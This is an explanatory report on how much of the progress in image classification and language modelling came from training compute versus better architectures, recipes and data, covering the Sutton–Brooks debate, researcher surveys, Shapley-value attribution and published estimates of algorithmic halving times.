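# Architecture or compute: what has driven progress in language processing and computer vision

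## What is being compared, and what do researchers believe about it?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images, and natural language processing (NLP) is the branch that deals with text. Since the early 2010s, both fields have come to rely on neural networks and have improved enormously, because developers used far more computation and data to train the networks and found better ways to design and train them. How much each change contributed matters for forecasting AI, because computation costs money and its growth may slow, whereas better methods come from research.

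### The inputs

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A laboratory can get more compute because chips have become cheaper or because it has bought more of them, so growth in compute does not always mean that hardware has become cheaper. Data means the quantity and quality of the images or text in the training set. Architecture is the design of the network, meaning which operations it performs and how they connect. The training recipe is everything else that developers choose about training: the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), the schedule on which the adjustments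 shrink, regularisation (measures that discourage the network from memorising its examples) and augmentation (cropping, flipping or recolouring images to get more examples from the same set).

These inputs can be defined separately, but in practice they depend on one another. For a transformer that passes once through its training text, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and doubling the text would double that figure unless the model were made smaller. A better architecture, a better recipe or cleaner data lowers the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. This reduction is software progress. Most studies call it algorithmic progress, although their measurements often include better data too.

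Three families of architecture come up repeatedly. The convolutional network, long the standard design for images, slides small filters across a picture, using the same parameters at every position. A filter that responds to an ear in the top left corner will therefore respond to the same ear in the bottom right, and the network does not have to learn this from examples. Later layers combine the responses of earlier ones, building shapes from edges and objects from shapes.

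Recurrent networks were the usual choice for text until the late 2010s. They process it one word at a time, carrying forward a summary of fixed size. The best-known version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997 and adds gates that control what the summary keeps and drops, which helps the network connect words that are far apart. Its drawback is that it must finish the calculation for word 499 before it can begin the one for word 500.

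The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for translation, removes that queue. At each position in the text, it calculates how relevant every other position is (in most language models, every earlier one) and mixes in information accordingly, an operation called attention. During training it can do this for all positions at once, which suits chips built for parallel arithmetic. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the length of the text. Even so, the transformer made it practical to use much more compute on a language model, so the effects of architecture and compute may be hard to separate.

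### Two yardsticks and a formula

The usual benchmark for images is ImageNet. Its standard version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 for testing. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly on its first guess. Because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, the practical limit on accuracy is a little below 100%.

For text, researchers have mostly used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. They calculate it by averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, then raising *e* to that average, which is called the model's loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. Two common benchmarks are the Penn Treebank, which has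 about a million words, mostly from the *Wall Street Journal*, and WikiText, whose larger version has some 100 million words from Wikipedia articles. Perplexities are comparable only on the same text with the same vocabulary. Results on these benchmarks are weak evidence of whether a modern assistant can debug a program or read an X-ray, but they are useful for this question because they span several generations of methods.

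A scaling law is a fitted formula that connects such an error to the resources that went into training. In its simplest form:

error = E + A / C^α

Here C is training compute, E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, A is a constant, and the exponent α determines how fast the rest, the reducible part, shrinks as compute grows. In an invented but plausible example for a language model, E is 2.0, α is 0.1, and a training run of 10^20 FLOP gives a loss of 3.0. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^−0.1, or 0.79, so the loss falls to 2.79 and the perplexity from about 20 to about 16. Another factor of ten brings the loss to 2.63. Halving the reducible part would take 2^10, or 1,024, times the original compute.

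Better methods lower A or raise α in the same formula. If a new method reaches 2.79 with the original 10^20 FLOP, it has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. Researchers call that factor of ten the method's compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by such gains.

### Sutton and Brooks

Researchers held strong opinions on this question long before most of the careful measurement. Richard Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from trial, error and reward, stated one of them in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short blog post that researchers still argue about. He argues that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet most researchers work as if the computation available to them will stay constant. That is nearly true over a single project, so they get ahead by building in what humans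 know about the problem. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge. He wrote that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation."

Sutton's evidence is a series of cases. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later the same approach succeeded in Go, combined with learning by self-play. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later moved the field further from such built-in knowledge. In vision, Sutton says, researchers have discarded the hand-designed features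 they once relied on, such as edges and generalised cylinders. He singles out search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. He grants that building in knowledge and using more computation "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to, because time spent on one is not spent on the other.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), using one of Sutton's own examples, image recognition. The best-known networks in that field were convolutional, and people designed convolution to handle objects that can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks estimated that making a network learn this as well would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. He also thought that the networks of the day had too little built in. One mistook a stop sign with bits of tape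 on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Humans don't make this error, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge colour under changing light.

More generally, Brooks argues that the total cost of a solution should be counted, including human labour, electricity and carbon. People still design the architecture and the training regime for each problem, and they still assemble and label the data. Brooks calls it sleight of hand to leave this labour out. He also doubted that Moore's law would keep making such solutions affordable, since growth in the amount of computation on a single chip was slowing. On that last point, Sutton's conclusion has held up better than his premise. Training compute kept growing fast, but largely because companies bought many more chips.

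Much of the disagreement between Sutton and Brooks is about whether convolution counts as built-in knowledge. Sutton lists symmetries among the things that researchers should stop building into their systems, but in the same essay he says that successful vision networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is a built-in symmetry, so Brooks has the stronger argument on this example. The example is weaker evidence against Sutton's broader claim, which compares methods with more built-in knowledge to methods with less, and later image models based on the transformer did give up most of what convolution had supplied. However, neither man measured anything. Sutton's cases are well-chosen successes, and they don't show how much of each success came from the hardware.

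Even if Sutton is right, that would not settle whether compute or architecture drove progress. The transformer is the kind of general method he recommends, one that uses a lot of compute, but it is also an architecture that somebody had to invent. A researcher could therefore accept the bitter lesson in full and still believe that new architectures produced half of the gains.

### What researchers answered when asked

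The best evidence of how widely language researchers shared Sutton's view is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey conducted in May and June 2022. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The published results cover only those 327, about 5% of all the researchers who met that standard. Only 17% agreed with a strong version of the case for scale, which was that, given the compute and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques will be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the widest gap between actual and predicted agreement in the survey.

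In the survey, 72% of respondents also thought that the field focused too much on scaling up models, while their average guess was that 58% would think so. Half thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong assumptions designed in by experts. Asked for the most likely source of influential advances over the next ten years, 33% chose better formulation of problems and tasks. Respondents had expected hardware and data scaling to be the most popular answer, but better formulation was.

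A researcher could credit compute with most of the past decade's progress and still not be among the 17%, because the statement is about whether scale will solve practically everything in future. The statement also combines compute and data, so the answers don't show what researchers think of each. The guess of 47% may partly reflect people who had no idea and picked the middle band, although that could hardly explain a gap of 30 points. The sample leaned towards universities (73%) and the United States (58%, against 35% of the membership of the field's main association). Michael and colleagues found that 82% of academics and 58% of those in industry thought private firms had too much influence, and people who thought so also tended to see too much focus on scale. A sample with more industry researchers would probably have shown more support for scale. The survey took place five months before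 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, reports a newer poll on a related question. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in October 2026 about artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of the researchers, 52.4% thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, 19.4% thought current methods suffice, and 26.2% thought they might. The 19.4% is close to the 17% of 2022, but the resemblance means little because the goal is different, "current methods" is not the same as scaling, and with 103 people the margin of error would be about eight points either way even in a random sample.

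The research group AI Impacts asked about past progress instead, which is closer to this report's question. Its surveys asked authors from leading machine learning conferences how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been if one input to AI research had been scarcer over the previous decade. The question first appeared in the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and returned in the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which drew 738 responses, some of them partial.

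| Input | What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress, 2016 (number of answers) | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware cost | A 5-fold fall in cost instead of a 20-fold fall | 50% (64) | 60% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% (59) | 50% |
| Training data | Half the effort put into datasets | 40% (71) | 50% |
| Funding | Half the money | 40% (68) | 35% |
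| Researcher effort | Half the effort | 30% (71) | 25% |

A third round, in 2023, drew responses from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those invited. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that cheaper computing again ranked first. Algorithms, which had tied for first in 2016 and for second in 2022, now tied for last with researcher effort. Yet the answers for the five inputs were fairly close, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver. They also suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question, because so many answers were exactly 0% or 100%.

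AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that researchers gave even odds to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Because expectations have shifted so fast, the 2022 and 2023 answers about inputs are best read as opinions of their time.

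In the hardware row, the cost of compute falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold, so a laboratory on a fixed budget ends the period with a quarter of the compute, not half. Budgets grew, though, and that growth, which also buys compute, is counted in the funding row together with salaries and everything else.

The medians for 2022 add up to 220%, and those for 2016 to 210%. If each input had contributed a separate share of progress, halving the inputs one at a time would remove half of each share, and the five losses would add up to about 50%. Medians do not have to add up exactly, but that alone can hardly explain a fourfold difference. Confusion may explain part of it. The other likely explanation is that respondents saw the inputs as complements, so that a good algorithm without the chips to run it, or the chips without the data, would have achieved much less. In that case the losses overlap,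 and compute's share depends on the rule chosen for dividing the overlap.

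## How can a gain be divided between compute and better methods?

An example with invented figures shows why it is hard to divide credit between causes whose effects overlap. An old image network, trained with little compute, labels 60% of test images correctly. Researchers then use more compute and a better method, and accuracy rises to 84%. To find out how much each change contributed, they also train the old network with more compute, and a network that uses the better method with the original amount of compute.

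| | Low compute | High compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old method | 60 | 70 |
| New method | 68 | 84 |

If compute comes first, it adds 10 points and the method then adds 14. If the method comes first, it adds 8 points and compute then adds 16. The total is 24 points either way, but compute's share depends on the order because each change adds more when the other is already in place.

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Compute gets (10 + 16) / 2 = 13 points, or 54% of the gain, and the method gets (14 + 8) / 2 = 11. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) divides progress among three causes, compute, data and methods, so there are six orders to average. The shares always add up to the whole gain, and interchangeable causes get equal shares.

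A cause's Shapley share can differ from the amount that would have been lost without that cause. Without the extra compute, accuracy in the example would have stopped at 68, losing 16 points, or two-thirds of the gain. Without the new method, it would have stopped 14 points short. Together these losses equal 125% of the gain. The losses in the AI Impacts surveys probably added up to so much for the same reason. The effect of a compute shortage on accuracy is the 16-point loss, not the 13-point Shapley share.

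In older branches of computing, researchers have tested all four combinations of old and new methods with old and new hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for programs that work out whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The old solvers solved an average of 26.3% of the problems on the old machine and 40.0% on the new one, while the new solvers solved 46.8% and 95.5%. The split depends on whether the solvers or the hardware are upgraded first, and averaging the two orders attributes 38 of the 69 percentage points gained to the solvers and 31 to the hardware. However, if a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group solves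 it, new solvers on the old machine tie with old solvers on the new one, at 124 problems each. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied 113 families of algorithms that solve their problems exactly. About half the families had barely improved since their discovery, while 14% had improved far faster than hardware. The share that outpaced hardware rose with problem size, from 18% at one thousand to 30% at one million and 43% at one billion. This would be expected if the number of steps grows more slowly with problem size in new algorithms than in old ones. For example, going from n steps to log n steps (in base 2) cuts the number of steps by a factor of 2 when n is 4 and a factor of 4 when n is 16.

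Neural networks are harder to test this way. No theorem gives the number of training steps a network needs to reach a given accuracy, and few people would pay to train a 2012 design with a 2023 budget only to measure its performance. Researchers therefore have plenty of evidence about the cells containing 60 and 84 but very little about the other two. They estimate the missing results in three main ways, all of which express the value of a method in units of compute.

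### Compute as a common currency

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the term compute-equivalent gain and set out how to calculate it:

1. Train a model without the innovation, using compute C as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the innovation, again using C, and measure its better performance.
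3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the innovation would need to match the better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues studied techniques that developers apply after the main training run. They relied on published results, which often gave them only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had about 20 times the training compute. On those benchmarks, the gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

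The size of the gain depends on the benchmark as much as on the innovation. InstructGPT was made by further training a model on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. The gain also depends on the model family and the amount of compute at which it is measured.

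Researchers estimate effective compute by multiplying physical compute by the total gain from better methods since a reference date. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain from better methods, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this part of their work speculative, partly because the 25-fold figure came from image recognition alone.

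Studies usually report the speed of gains from better methods as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. With a halving time of h months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year. A halving time of eight months gives a yearly factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and one of sixteen months gives 2^0.75, or about 1.7. Over eight years, the first rate compounds to a factor of 4,096 and the second to 64.

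### Fixing the performance and tracking the compute

The most direct method is to choose a level of performance and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the convolutional network that set off a wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They trained later networks from scratch, mostly using public code, and counted the compute each needed to match AlexNet. They calculated this by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the training set and the number of passes. They then kept only the networks that needed less compute than every earlier one. On a line fitted to those results, the compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

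One method is to look for later systems that matched an earlier system's capability with less compute. This requires hardly any theory about how compute and accuracy are related, so it is a useful check on methods that require more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses such cases to check a fitted model of progress. It also holds compute roughly constant and looks at how far capability rose.

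The weakness of this approach is that records are scarce. According to an essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, which calls the approach "lines on a graph", each line often rests on a handful of models, and some lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

The split also depends on the performance target. Old networks can reach an easy target with more compute, so new methods seem to save little. They might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target, so methods seem to account for nearly all of the gain. Erdil and Besiroglu used their own fitted model to estimate how quickly better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60% top-1 accuracy and 0.67 months, about three weeks, for 88%.

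The measurement also leaves out the inventions that made AlexNet possible, because it begins only when somebody first reaches the target. Hernandez and Brown thought that such first achievements were probably a larger part of progress than the savings they could observe, and that 44-fold might therefore be a serious underestimate.

### Putting the calendar year into a scaling law

The second approach uses every suitable model, whether or not it set a record. Researchers collect each model's error, resources and release date, and fit a scaling law with one extra term. In its simplest form:

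error = E + A · e^(−kt) / C^α

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and k is the yearly rate at which the reducible error shrinks at constant compute. The year is a proxy for all the architectures, recipes and datasets that came into use over time.

Suppose the fit gives k = 0.1 and α = 0.1 (invented figures again). A model trained one year later with the same compute then has a reducible error about 10% lower. To get that reduction from compute alone, a laboratory would need e^(k/α), or 2.7, times as much. Better methods therefore multiply effective compute by 2.7 each year, and the halving time is 12 × ln 2 × α/k, or 8.3 months.

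*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with separate terms for parameters and training text, each with its own yearly gain. Because training compute is roughly six times the product of the two, the gains multiply. For example, if models came to need half the parameters every 24 months and half the text every 12 months, the compute they need would halve every 8 months. The paper's actual estimate of the halving time was also about 8 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu found about 9 months for images.

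A cruder version omits the year term and attributes the leftover growth to better methods. It divides the growth of performance by how strongly performance responds to compute, which gives the growth of effective compute, and then subtracts the growth of physical compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies this to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. It estimates that better methods increase effective compute about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. The remainder also includes any errors in the other two quantities, which helps explain the wide interval.

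A fitted formula makes a Shapley calculation possible by predicting a value for each missing cell, so the result depends on those predictions. Compute grew as methods improved, so the data mostly pair old methods with little compute and new methods with a lot. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations. It means that many different divisions of the credit fit the data almost equally well.

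The answer is also very sensitive to α, because the yearly gain depends on k divided by α. In the example above, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut the yearly gain from 2.7-fold to 1.6-fold.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the exponents may be biased because the formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. In reality some have better methods than others, and a laboratory decides how much compute and data to use after seeing, in small experiments, how good its methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, some of the benefit of their methods is attributed to data, and the fit understates progress in methods. If good methods let a laboratory stay ahead with less data, the fit overstates that progress. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year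 was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between quality of methods and quantity of data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

Whitfill suspects that the language study overstates progress. Experiments that hold methods constant give an exponent for data of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04, so the estimated rate of progress could be about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from eight months to six years, and the yearly factor would drop from 2.8 to 1.12. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure very much a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Still, one of them, writing in the Epoch AI newsletter, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The published confidence intervals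 look too narrow because they leave out this source of error, though the objection does not establish that progress was slow.

### Retraining old and new methods side by side

Whitfill would prefer to address this with experiments in which the researcher sets how much compute each method gets, instead of leaving it to a laboratory's commercial judgement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started with a small modern transformer and put back older components, such as an older optimiser, one at a time. After each change, they retrained the network and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss on the same kind of text. The ratio between the compute needed before and after the change is the component's compute-equivalent gain.

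They then trained old and new models at several sizes so they could treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with C. If f(C) is constant, one number describes the innovation at every scale. If f(C) rises with C, the gain measured in a small run understates the gain in a large one.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the single changes they tested gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, predicts a combined gain of a factor of 21.7, but they measured 7.9 when they tested the changes together. The two causes in the accuracy example reinforced each other, but the effects of these changes partly overlap, so multiplying figures from separate papers will probably overstate the combined gain.

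An experiment can vary compute and methods separately, whereas in the historical data they changed together. It can also assign a gain to a particular invention, which a year term can't do. But the transformers in this study had only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI the largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP. The estimate for 2023 is an extrapolation to models with more than ten thousand times as much compute.

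Equal conditions are also hard to arrange, because settings that suit one method may work badly for another. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD, an older optimiser, when training on more than 128 examples at a time. But they cite other researchers who, with the right settings, almost closed the gap between SGD and its modern replacement. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on scaling LSTMs, so a comparison today may overstate the transformer's advantage.

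Experiments that hold the training text constant leave out whatever developers gained by choosing better text. Comparisons of published models include that gain but mix it with all the others. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), for example, acknowledges that its estimates of compute-equivalent gain cannot account for differences in training data between models.

Whitfill also suggests looking for an outside event that changed how much compute some laboratories had without changing their methods. Even a delayed shipment of chips would not be a clean test, because a laboratory that is short of chips has more reason to look for efficient methods.

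### Shares of accuracy and shares of effective compute

Even with perfect measurements, "compute's share of progress" could mean two things. One is compute's share of the growth in effective compute. Researchers calculate this share on a logarithmic scale because the gains from physical compute and better methods multiply. If physical compute grew 1,000-fold and better methods were worth a factor of 10, effective compute grew 10,000-fold, and physical compute supplied three of the four powers of ten, or 75%.

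The other is a share of the points gained on a benchmark, and the two shares can differ widely near the top of a benchmark. Suppose accuracy starts at 60, the better methods alone would raise it to 88, the extra compute alone would raise it to 90, and both together raise it to 91. Compute adds 30 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is 16.5 of the 31 points, or 53%. The inputs have not changed, but the rule splits the credit almost evenly because either one alone is nearly enough to reach the ceiling.

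Ho and colleagues divide the gain in two ways. First, they roughly estimate that from 2014 to 2023, physical compute grew about a millionfold, while better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute therefore accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. Second, they use a Shapley analysis to divide the fall in perplexity, and attribute 60% to 95% of it to scaling up models and data, depending on which two models they compare.

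## How much of the progress in image classification came from compute?

Most of the figures people quote on this question come from two studies, both of which start in 2012 with AlexNet. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), AlexNet beat its rivals in that year's ImageNet contest by about 11 percentage points. Neither study measures how much of that margin came from better methods.

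### Training the old networks again

Hernandez and Brown used public code, largely from the programming library PyTorch, and kept most of its settings. Their target was AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's first five guesses.

AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the images. EfficientNet-b0, a Google network from 2019, reached the target in four, and each pass took half as many operations. Together these account for the 44-fold fall in compute behind the 16-month halving time. Earlier record holders had a different mix of savings. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, so the net saving was only 4.3-fold. The first ShuffleNet, designed for phones, needed 3.8 times fewer passes and 5.5 times fewer operations per pass, a 21-fold saving.

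Hernandez and Brown credit these savings to several inventions. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network during training, and its inventors reported that it let a network match an earlier one with 14 times less compute. Residual connections let information skip past layers. Sparser designs drop many of the connections between layers, and architecture search uses a program to try out designs. Choosing a suitable size also helped. A shrunken version of ResNet-50, a well-known network from 2015, needed 2.1 times less compute than the full-sized one to reach AlexNet's accuracy. But Hernandez and Brown ran few tests that removed one invention at a time, so their list is mostly informed judgement.

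The training recipe also affected the measured saving. For every network except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown replaced a stepped learning-rate schedule with a smooth one, which often made the saving two to four times larger but hardly changed final accuracy. The 44-fold figure also depends on when AlexNet's developers stopped training. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the measured saving to 30-fold.

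Measuring progress by the compute needed to match AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy tends to understate it, because methods whose main benefit is higher final accuracy count for little or nothing. VGG-11, for example, needed more compute than AlexNet at every level of accuracy that AlexNet reached, so it was a step backwards by this measure, even though its final accuracy was higher. Hernandez and Brown also tried a higher threshold, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. The compute needed to reach it fell 10-fold in four years, halving every 17 months, so raising the threshold that far barely changed the measured rate of progress.

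*AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's summary of the study, compares the 44-fold saving with the 11-fold gain that Moore's law would have given over the same period. This comparison accounts for the falling price of computation but not the growth in budgets, so we can't use it to work out what share of the progress came from compute.

### A formula for accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu addressed that question by fitting a formula to published results. They extended a dataset of 124 ImageNet models that Neil Thompson and colleagues compiled in 2020. They took at most three models from any one paper and left out re-implementations of older networks because they found the reported accuracies unreliable. They also left out models that involved architecture search, a rule that would exclude EfficientNet, the end point of the 44-fold saving. Most papers do not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu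 estimated it from the architecture, the number of images and the number of passes, or from training time and chip speed.

Their formula, leaving out random error, is:

accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images ÷ AlexNet's images)

The function S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. AlexNet used about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP of compute and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Because the formula multiplies the two curves, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy, however plentiful the other is.

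For AlexNet, the two factors are 0.71 and 0.86, which gives a predicted accuracy of 61%, compared with an actual accuracy of about 63%. The formula predicts 66% with ten times the compute alone and 62% with ten times the images alone.

With the published coefficients, the halving time is 12 × ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159, or about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months, the figure others quote, which they got by refitting the formula to 100 resampled versions of the dataset and averaging the results. In some of those versions the year coefficient is close to zero, which makes the halving time very long and raises the average. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, so a year of better methods could have had the same effect as multiplying compute by anything from 1.4 to 10.

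Better methods seem to have reduced the need for compute much more than the need for data. The year coefficient in D is only 0.019, and its interval includes zero. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute-saving part of the progress from methods was 4 to 11 times as large as the data-saving part. This result is less certain than the one about compute, because the dataset contains little information about the effect of more images. Erdil and Besiroglu added a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero because, without it, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for the effect of data.

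### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu then used Shapley values to divide the gain between pairs of well-known models. BiT-L is a large convolutional network that Google published in 2019. ViT-H/14 and ViT-e are Google's vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. ResNeXt-101 is a convolutional network from 2016.

| From | To | Methods | Compute | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
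| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no change |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

In its summary of the study, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the overall progress to compute, 45% to better methods and 10% to data. The shares hardly change on a log-odds scale, which gives more weight to gains near the top of the benchmark. From AlexNet to ViT-e, for example, compute's share is 42.6% on that scale instead of 43.6%.

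One column of the original table contains a mistake. It lists the fall in error as 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50, 10.4 points from ResNet-50 to BiT-L, and 24.2 points from AlexNet to BiT-L, but the last figure should be the sum of the first two. The shares come from the fitted formula, so the mistake may not affect them.

Methods account for a much smaller share of the gain between pairs of models when the earlier one dates from 2015 or 2016. AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained on the same 1.28 million images, and compute grew little between them by later standards, so most of the gain had to come from design and training recipe. After that, large companies began training on hundreds of millions of images. ViT-H/14 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. That is about 8,500 times AlexNet's compute.

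The lower share does not show that research slowed down. The formula assumes that methods improved at the same rate every year, so their share falls when compute and data grow faster. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too few models from the early years to estimate one that varied over time, and they warn readers not to take it as a finding. There is some evidence that the rate did change. *Which Transformer to Favor* (2023) compared vision models by accuracy and by how many images they process per second, and found that the best combinations of the two improved only marginally after 2020. However, processing speed is not the same as training compute.

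The same coefficients give a rough estimate of how image classification would have progressed without the extra compute. With the training set held at 1.28 million images, the formula predicts 61% accuracy for AlexNet. Eight years of better methods at AlexNet's compute raise this to 78%, as does 8,500 times the compute with 2012 methods. Both together give 85%. The Shapley rule gives compute half the credit, but better methods and more compute could largely substitute for each other in this range, so accuracy would still have risen by 17 of the 24 points without the extra compute.

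Nobody trained the networks in the two middle cases, so those numbers are only predictions. The closest thing to a test is a small experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe. He added modern techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and more than halved its error rate, with no extra compute or data. But a miniature vision transformer performed poorly when he limited it to the old network's compute. Some newer designs may therefore be useful only with a lot of compute, which makes it harder to separate the contribution of design from that of compute.

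### How firm is the estimate?

Erdil and Besiroglu's halving times for targets between 60% and 88% top-1 accuracy show where the estimate breaks down:

| Target accuracy | Halving time in months |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The estimate is fairly stable for accuracy targets up to 80% but falls to 0.7 months at 88%, probably because of the data factor. With 1.28 million images and the methods of 2012, that factor is 0.86, so no amount of compute could have produced an accuracy of 88%. Better methods raise this limit a little each year. When the target is just below the limit, even a tiny rise saves an enormous amount of compute, so the 0.7-month figure is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

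The low accuracy bar explains very little of the gap between the two studies, though Erdil and Besiroglu cite it as one reason for Hernandez and Brown's slower rate. At 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's, Erdil and Besiroglu's own formula gives 7.7 months, still less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

Their other explanation is that re-implemented networks benefit from faster software libraries, which hides some of the progress. This is not very convincing either, because a faster library gets more operations per second out of a chip but hardly changes how many operations a network needs. It should affect the comparison mainly where Erdil and Besiroglu inferred compute from training time. The two studies may not disagree at all, because 16 months lies well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months, as Epoch AI points out.

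The fit is somewhat fragile. Quite different sets of coefficients match the data almost equally well, and one of these alternatives fits best in 2% to 5% of the resampled datasets, depending on the exact version of the formula. The paper also labels the same intervals 95% in one place and 90% in another.

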